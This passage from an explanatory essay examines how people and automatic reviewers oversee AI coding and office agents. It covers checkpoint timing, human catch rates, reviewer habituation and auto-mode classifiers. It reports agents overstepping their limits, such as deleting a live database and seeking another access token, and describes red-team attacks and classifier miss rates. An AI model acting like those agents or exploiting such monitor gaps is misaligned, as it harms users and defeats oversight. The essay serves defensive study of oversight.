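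Self-repair is hard to rely on. Agents fixed 55% of their errors in the desktop tasks but only 33% in the web tasks, and a few repairs took dozens of steps. When an agent repaired only some of its errors, it completed the task 18% of the time, no more often than when it repaired none. The models in the study date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from more errors than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

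The model also works only when each step is clearly right or wrong. Items on a shopping list fit this, but a literature search can be partly useful, and a dead end may have been worth exploring. AI judges also struggle to tell reasonable exploration from wasted effort, according to *AgentProcessBench* (2026).

Another assumption is that the person always recognises an error and can find where it began. As runs grew longer in *AgentProcessBench*, AI judges' ability to locate the first error declined more than their ability to judge single steps. People may well have similar trouble with a long log. A check that misses an error also marks wrong work as verified, so a person who later notices a problem will start searching after the point where it began.

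Finally, the model includes only time, and it gives the agent's time the same weight as the person's. For 78% of the total time in the experiment, the participant was waiting while the agent worked. Someone who leaves the agent running in the background loses little when it repeats a few steps, but each call back to check interrupts whatever they are doing. If redo time is ignored, the rule of thumb puts the checks in the earlier example roughly twice as far apart.

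### When a step cannot be undone

The schedule can be badly wrong when a mistake does more than waste time. For a 16-step task with 99% reliability per step, the model's schedule has a single check at the end. If step 9 sends an email to a customer, that check comes seven steps after the email goes out, too late to stop it.

There is about a 9% chance that the email is wrong or rests on an earlier mistake. If a wrong email takes an hour to put right, sending it unchecked costs about five minutes on average. A one-minute check that catches seven errors in ten would save more than three and a half of those minutes, so it is easily worth making. In general, a check before an irreversible step pays off when:

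chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of the error > cost of the check

Besides taking time to fix, an error can lose money, damage trust or harm somebody else, though these effects are harder to estimate than seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves them out, and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent seems.

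A checkpoint before an action has to show the reviewer the action itself. A reviewer who sees only that the earlier steps went well can't tell that the agent is about to write to the wrong customer. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies automatic checks made before an agent acts, argues that checks made afterwards miss errors that raise no alarm. A check made beforehand will sometimes refuse a valid action, but the agent can then try again.

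Repeating an irreversible step doesn't undo a mistake in it, so somebody has to find a compensating action, a later action that offsets the first one, such as sending a correction notice.

Designers can often rearrange the work so that one check covers several irreversible steps. In the invoice example, the agent could read all 200 invoices and draft every email before it sends any. The clerk would then check the drafts against the invoices in one sitting. Rearranging doesn't work if a later step depends on the reply to an earlier email, and a very long batch may be too much for one person to review properly.

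### Approving the plan first

The earliest possible checkpoint comes before the agent starts work, when it proposes a plan for the person to edit or approve. Zhou and colleagues' model treats the starting state as always correct, which amounts to assuming that the agent has understood the task. But they note that early errors often stem from a badly communicated goal. Plan approval gives the person a chance to catch these errors before any work depends on them.

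Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that works this way. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its intended steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only when the user accepts. Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning and hope for four benefits:

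- It can expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task.
- Users can add what they know. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells it can change the shop.
- Users may be better than the agent at planning some kinds of task.
- Users who know the plan may not have to watch the work as closely.

The last benefit is the riskiest to count on, because a good plan does not guarantee that the agent will carry it out well.

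*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea further for scientific researchers. A researcher and an agent write the plan together in a shared document, and each can carry out some of the steps. For example, the agent might search for papers and the researcher might judge which ones matter. Because the agent needs the researcher's contribution to continue, this involves a person at chosen points in the work without a separate approval request. According to Mozannar and colleagues, though, Cocoa cannot revise the plan outside the planning phase or hand a step over to the person midway, both of which Magentic-UI allows.

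Revision matters because a plan can contain only what the agent knows at the start. Mozannar and colleagues give as examples a product that has sold out and an agent that departs from the agreed steps. The two deletions described earlier would also have been hard to spot in a plan. "Clear the old test copy and rebuild it" sounds harmless, and a reader couldn't tell from it that folders in the copy lead to the live project. The agent at PocketOS could not have listed its search for another access token, because it hadn't yet run into the problem that prompted the search.

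Plans also leave out detail. "Pay the approved invoices" may be what the company wants, but it doesn't show that the agent has read $1,250 as $12,500. A more detailed plan would show more but take longer to read, and a person can overlook an error in either kind of plan.

An approved plan should therefore not count as permission for everything the agent does. The system can record which accounts, folders, recipients and spending limits the plan covers, and require a new approval when the agent wants to go beyond them. It would still ask before each irreversible step whose details were unknown when the person accepted the plan. For the invoice agent, the clerk could approve the general procedure at 2 p.m. but would still have to see the emails before they go out. If the agent then proposed changing a supplier's bank details, it would have to stop because the plan did not include that change.

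## How much people can review and how much they miss

In the 16-step example, a one-minute check on the email to the customer was worthwhile on the assumption that it caught seven errors in ten. In an experiment published in August 2026, people approving an agent's commands refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones. At that rate, the check would take a minute and save about 40 seconds on average. Anyone who relies on human review therefore needs some idea of its catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses.

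### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that the company used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic reviewer. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

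The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat.

This decline looks like habituation, but it comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Unless the timing was random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, also proposes, only as a hypothesis for others to test, that people review less closely as requests pile up.

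A cautious designer might want to keep both checks. According to Anthropic, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other counts follow from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

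Between them, they stopped 943 commands. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Here the testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people too. The combined figure also assumes that people would behave the same way alongside an automatic reviewer, which the experiment didn't test. They might relax because a program has already checked, or concentrate better because they see only a few requests a day.

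One reason to be careful with these results is that Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for a change to it. Another is that it gives no rate of false refusals (harmless actions that a reviewer blocks), and even a program that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

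The testers also weren't working on their own code. People in a disposable test environment have less reason to refuse a destructive command than people connected to their employer's database. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, so it's hard to say in which direction the setting biased the result.

Dangerous requests were also rare, at one per session. People did much better in another experiment from August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants who approved actions one at a time each saw about seven requests that went beyond the agent's task. Together they allowed 96 of 238 such requests, refusing about 60%. Going beyond the task is not the same as being dangerous, and this analysis was exploratory, but the gap between 14% and 60% shows how much a catch rate depends on the situation.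 Anthropic's setup is probably the closer match for an agent that seldom does anything dangerous.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users in the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

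### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through without reading. They may well do so, but we can't tell from the approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%.

In that example, only one in 1,000 requests is dangerous and the person refuses 13.6% of those, so they read about 7,400 requests for each dangerous one they catch. At five seconds per request, that takes about ten hours.

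Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans in ordinary language are easier to judge than commands, and there are fewer of them. But many of the people who reject a plan probably just want the work done differently. The rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support the idea that habit plays a part. Software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust, which is a problem for any product that uses past approvals to decide when to stop asking.

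Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it would do.

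Even people who make an effort can miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that produced code with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. An overseer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the work is right, since participants were about equally confident in every task but found far more of the defects in some than in others.

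### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects visual searches, such as those for weapons in bags or tumours on scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

The effect also appears when experts do their real job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read in that time. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added scans. When six of them later read just those 100 scans in a single session, so that half the scans showed cancer, they missed only 12%. All six found seven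 of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal screening.

The two conditions differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists knew the later session was a study. Motivation is unlikely to explain the result, though, since if anything they should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything start to demand stronger evidence before they report something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from other items, but it had a large effect on how much evidence they needed before saying "yes". Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

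The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone who approves an agent's commands may get similar feedback each time a command runs without visible trouble. If an error shows up only weeks later, that feedback makes the agent look safer than it is.

Mind wandering may matter as much as the evidence people demand. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare. If the same is true of approval requests, reducing their number should help more than reminding people to be careful.

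Most other remedies have failed, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before they answered did not solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had yet to look at. Becker and colleagues had more success when they planted known targets in 50 extra displays and mixed these into a search. People found more of the real targets, though the benefit was largely limited to those that resembled the planted ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Planted errors in an agent's work would probably have to resemble the mistakes it actually makes, which are hard to know in advance.

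Reading a command differs from scanning an image, so the size of the effect may differ too. If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors, but fewer errors can still get through in total. Suppose the mammogram figures applied to 1,000 actions by an agent. A reviewer would miss 12% of the errors if half the actions were wrong, letting 60 through, and 30% if only 1% were wrong, letting 3 through. The designer can't assume that the reviewer's catch rate will stay the same after the agent improves.

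### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers change over months, which a one-session experiment can't show. It covers 11,429 reviews written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pieces of agent-written code for open-source projects.

The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comparing the early and late parts of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each part averages over the gradual change. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

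Easier work could explain this without any loss of attention, so Yu and colleagues looked for signs of it:

- The median size of the agents' submissions stayed flat, so reviewers weren't just getting shorter changes to read.
- A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did.
- Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

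These checks rule out shorter submissions and general leniency as explanations, but not better code. An agent can write a better change of the same length, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. Comparing the effects of experience and date should help, because an improved agent would look better to new and experienced reviewers alike. But the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time.

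Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the change, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They acknowledge that some of the change may be reasonable trust. The study did not measure how many defects the reviewers let through, which would be necessary to tell the two apart.

Workload may also have played a part, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog. People can also choose to pay less attention to approvals when they watch the agent in other ways. The experienced Claude Code users, for example, used automatic approval more but also interrupted more often. A code reviewer who sees only the finished change can't interrupt the agent while it works.

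### Losing the skill to judge

Even attentive reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the "ironies of automation": the more an automated system does, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. This leaves the operator least prepared for the rare cases that most need a person.

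Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI agents, too, "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people have fewer chances to look for evidence or weigh alternatives themselves. Developers become less familiar with the code they review and find even simple problems harder to fix. Beginners may never learn the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training may favour agents that produce smooth summaries, which make careful review less likely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

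Direct evidence for loss of skill is limited. In the best-known case, doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The other evidence is experience from aviation and some small or correlational studies, while research on earlier technologies mostly counts against loss of skill.

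Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow the plan while the agent carries it out. This difference makes the overseer's task harder, but people might still learn to do it.

The paper's suggested remedies include regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors, with a break or retraining for people who miss them. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved. Practice takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and measuring how closely people review is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. Practice is still a sensible precaution where staff would have to take over if the agent failed, because if a company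 waits for firm evidence, its staff may no longer be able to do the job.

### Eight tutors and a repetitive job

Overseers also need a reason to keep paying attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Each week, besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant and write feedback on its behavior.

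The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task boring and repetitive. They couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the course it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it affect students. The tutors were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor noticed that they had judged something a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

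In week nine, Faas and colleagues added several features to the interface and used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could discuss interesting ones with each other. The filter made the work less monotonous, and the page gave them a sense of community. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, since they had seen it change the assistant only once.

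Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard for what counts as a mistake and show where reviewers disagree, but somebody in charge has to set that standard. Without one, nobody can calculate a catch rate, because reviewers will disagree about which actions they should have refused.

The study involved only eight people, who used the new features for about three weeks. It recorded how they experienced the work, not how many errors they found, so it can't show that more satisfying work leads to better oversight. Even so, it takes little effort to tell overseers what counts as an error and what happened after they reported one.

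### How many agents one person can supervise

One person may also have several agents to oversee. Researchers who study robots have a formula for how many of them one person can handle, a number that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, named in their title. In the terms used here:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes (its unattended time) and then needs 4 minutes of a person's attention (its attention time), one person can keep 20 / 4 + 1 = 6 agents running. This number is called the fan-out. While one agent works, the person spends 4 minutes on each of the other five, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

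This schedule leaves no slack. The person is busy for all 24 minutes of every cycle, and the agents have to need help exactly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that the formula also leaves out waiting. An agent may have to wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add the waiting time to the attention time:

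fan-out = unattended time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits an average of four minutes, the result falls from 6 to 3.5, so one person can handle three agents.

Cummings and Mitchell studied 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for attention lowered the predicted number that one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting came from problems that people hadn't noticed. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and they may not apply to office software. But unnoticed problems are likely to matter there too, because an agent that has misunderstood its task doesn't alert anyone.

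Performance dropped sharply in the cited research once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four agents would keep the operator busy for 16 minutes out of 24, or 67%, and a fifth agent would raise that to 83%.

People can only estimate how long an agent can safely work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, both overestimated that number. The paper's own model predicts that the shortfall grows as people's time estimates get worse.

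Even a corrected formula counts how many agents a person can keep working, not how many errors that person will catch. Someone who skims each summary for one minute instead of checking the work for four raises their fan-out from six to 21, because the formula includes the time spent on review but not its quality. Longer runs don't necessarily raise fan-out, because they leave more to check. If an agent works for 100 minutes and its output takes 20 minutes to review, fan-out is still six.

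An overseer who divides their time between agents is also away from each one for most of the cycle. With six agents, a mistake made just after the overseer moves on will go unseen for about 20 minutes, which may be longer than its intervention window.

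## Leaving routine checks to rules and automatic reviewers

A person who looks after six agents can't approve every command they run, but software can take over most of these decisions. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. A standing rule is a permission or prohibition that somebody sets in advance and the system applies without asking again. An automatic reviewer, usually a second AI model, judges actions as they come up.

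| | Sandbox | Standing rules | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The folders, networks and accounts the agent may use | Patterns to compare with each action, marked allow, ask or never | The proposed action, the user's request and a policy |
| What comes out | The action works or fails | The action runs, stops or goes to a person | Allow or block, usually with a reason |
| Upkeep | New settings whenever the work needs another tool or site | New rules for new tools, and removal of old ones | A list of trusted places, test cases, and a little time and money per check |
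| Usual failure | Harm within the limits, or limits that are too wide | A rule that is too broad, or an action it doesn't recognise | A wrong judgement, often about what the user agreed to |

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products in April 2026. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could reach and 14 let them write policies, but none used a model to check actions against the user's intentions. That last count is out of date, because automatic reviewers are now the default in Claude Code and, for new users, in Cursor.

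### Limiting what the agent can touch

A sandbox can block an action without anyone judging whether the action is sensible. If a command tries to delete a file outside the permitted folder, the deletion fails, even if the command looked harmless to everyone who read it.

Sandboxes also make many approval requests unnecessary, because a command that can't reach anything important needs less checking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer requests in the company's internal use.

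The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. People therefore tend to widen the limits when work gets stuck. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow them again. They cite an incident in July 2025 when the Replit coding agent deleted a live database. The sandbox settings had given a development task write access to production systems.

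A sandbox may also leave some of an agent's tools unrestricted. According to Anthropic, the one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and any connected external tools still run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine covers those too. Even then, an agent can leak whatever it can read if it has network access, and it can damage any project it can write to. The invoice agent needs the ledger, the mail system and the payment system to do its job, so it could still pay the wrong amount from inside a sandbox.

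### Rules that people write

Standing rules give the same action the same answer every time, and anyone can read the rule afterwards to see why. But people write them too broadly. Anthropic reports that, among Claude Code's command-line users, 5% have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing any program in a language such as Python. (It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who write rules.) The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, since a Python program can also delete files or send data.

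Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, trace part of the problem to the approval request itself. The "always allow" button usually covers a whole tool, so a user who clicks it to let an agent search a folder of sales documents also lets it search the rest of the disk. Their prototype, ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as one file or one folder. It allows later actions within the chosen limits and asks the user again when an action would go outside them.

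Sixteen people tried ConLeash and a conventional interface on different tasks. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional interface, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. ConLeash used their earlier answers to decide 41.9% of the agent's actions without another request. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to enforce.

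Using "always allow" more often is safer only if people choose limits that suit the task. A session of nine tasks can't show whether they would keep those limits narrow over months of work. ConLeash relies on a language model to work out what each action would touch. This took 4.69 seconds per action in tests, and a mistake can cause ConLeash to skip a needed permission request or make an unnecessary one. It also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today".

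### When people chose "ask"

ConLeash builds its rules from decisions people make during the work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested rules that people wrote beforehand. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

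One group of participants approved every action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model passed on some actions | Wrote rules |
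|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead under the rules, and only 15 ran automatically. The experiment doesn't show why they approved more.

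Not everyone should choose "never", because "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. But every action involving private information went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, and only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose it. The rule writers had no way of knowing this in advance. A preview of the actions each rule would cover might have helped, as the paper suggests.

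The 53.9% in the middle column shows how often participants refused the seven excessive actions, not how well an automatic reviewer works alone, because the model passed all seven to them. The difference between that group and the rule writers was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended, though leaving them out gave a similar result. People might choose stricter rules in real use, since nobody's own money or messages were at stake in the study.

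A strict rule's reliability also depends on the program that decides when it applies. In a separate test, a model sorted software tools into categories by reading their descriptions. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### One action through auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines standing rules with an automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them.

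As Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes it, the command goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules. A matching rule normally settles the matter, by allowing the command, refusing it or asking the user. Very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, don't count in auto mode. Suppose that no rule matches here.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions such as protected settings. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes on to the classifier.
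3. The classifier compares the command with its policy and the user's request. The request didn't say which branches to delete, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Deletion from the server is also hard to undo, so the classifier blocks the command.
4. The agent receives the reason for the block. It can look for a safer route, such as deleting only the local copies, or ask the user which branches to remove.

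The user also gets a notification and can approve the blocked action. A message in the conversation can also lift a block if it names the specific thing at risk. "You can delete branches" would probably be too general. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, no message is enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. When the agent runs with no user to prompt, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

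Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong argument couldn't sway the classifier's decision, and the results because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions.

The classifier also takes account of limits the user has set in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared server). But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

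On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise.

### The price of fewer false refusals

The tester experiment gave no rate of false refusals, but Anthropic published one for an earlier version of the classifier. That version worked in two stages. The first was a quick yes-or-no check that was biased towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reasoned more carefully about the same material.

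On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the second check reduced that to 0.4%. The agent usually has to retry once after each false refusal.

The second look also let more bad actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The first check missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. These rates are rough because there were only 52 cases, but the company accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. A team might prefer the stricter setting only for irreversible actions.

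Each check also takes time and uses the model, though Anthropic no longer charges for this on its individual and Team plans. An organisation has to specify which code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier may block routine internal work.

### Cursor and Codex

Cursor's Auto-review works similarly, except that its reviewer can open files in the project. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that whether a command to run a script is safe can depend on what the script contains. Rules and sandboxing settle most actions without the reviewer. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it receives and sends the agent an explanation, which often lets the agent continue by another route. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

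These figures measure how often the reviewer blocks actions, not how many of the blocks were justified or how many dangerous actions got through. The two percentages also count different things, since one chat can contain many reviewed actions.

Gomes and McPeak are more open than most about the work of maintaining an automatic reviewer. They began with 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own work and added artificial examples of rarer dangers. Whenever they changed the policy, they had to relabel or rebuild the test cases. They also ran the same cases repeatedly, because the reviewer sometimes allowed an action on one run and blocked it on the next. Inconsistent results usually meant that the policy was unclear.

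OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works within fixed limits, and the reviewer sees only eligible requests to go beyond them. In a March 2026 sample of its own work, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests. Like the 97% approval rate among people, this figure doesn't measure the catch rate. The arrangement keeps reviews rare, but nobody reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox.

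### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

In the comparison of real sessions described earlier, auto mode had the lower rate of serious unrequested harm (2.4% against 6.3%), and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. But the comparison included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

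Those percentages therefore don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, but if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would appear in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the ranking. If the AI model that graded the sessions shares the classifier's blind spots, it will also have missed some of the harm that the classifier let through.

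Apollo Research, one of two outside companies that tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. There, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

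Trajectory Labs tried to hijack an agent through material it reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode off, so the test mostly measures the models' own resistance to such attacks. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

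### Judging what a command does

One independent test produced much worse results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The result depends on the project's files, which a reviewer that reads only the command doesn't see. The deletion of 48,000 files in September involved a similar problem, because the links to the live project were on the disk, not in the command.

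Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first had 682 reasonable-looking requests that could easily lead to harm, and the second had 102 tasks in which a tool did something destructive that its name didn't reveal. To compare systems fairly, they used models from companies other than Anthropic as both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

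| | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Auto mode's classifier replaced by a check of observed effects | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The replacement, called Caper, runs each command in an isolated container after saving the container's state. It records which files changed and what the command tried to send, then gives a reviewing model a short summary. Caper keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

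Reading the code is not an adequate substitute for running it. In a further comparison, a model that predicted a command's effects from the command and the files it used prevented at least as much harm as using the observed effects, but it blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, compared with 1.0% when the observed effects were used. Observing the effects added only about half a second to each approved command.

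This approach suits files much better than emails or payments. Restoring a saved copy can't recall a message that has been sent, so Caper blocks network access during the trial run and can only report that the program tried to connect. A harmful program might also behave differently on a later run. Caper would help with an agent that edits a spreadsheet, but it could do little more for the invoice agent's payments and emails than show what the agent was about to send.

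### Whether the user wanted it

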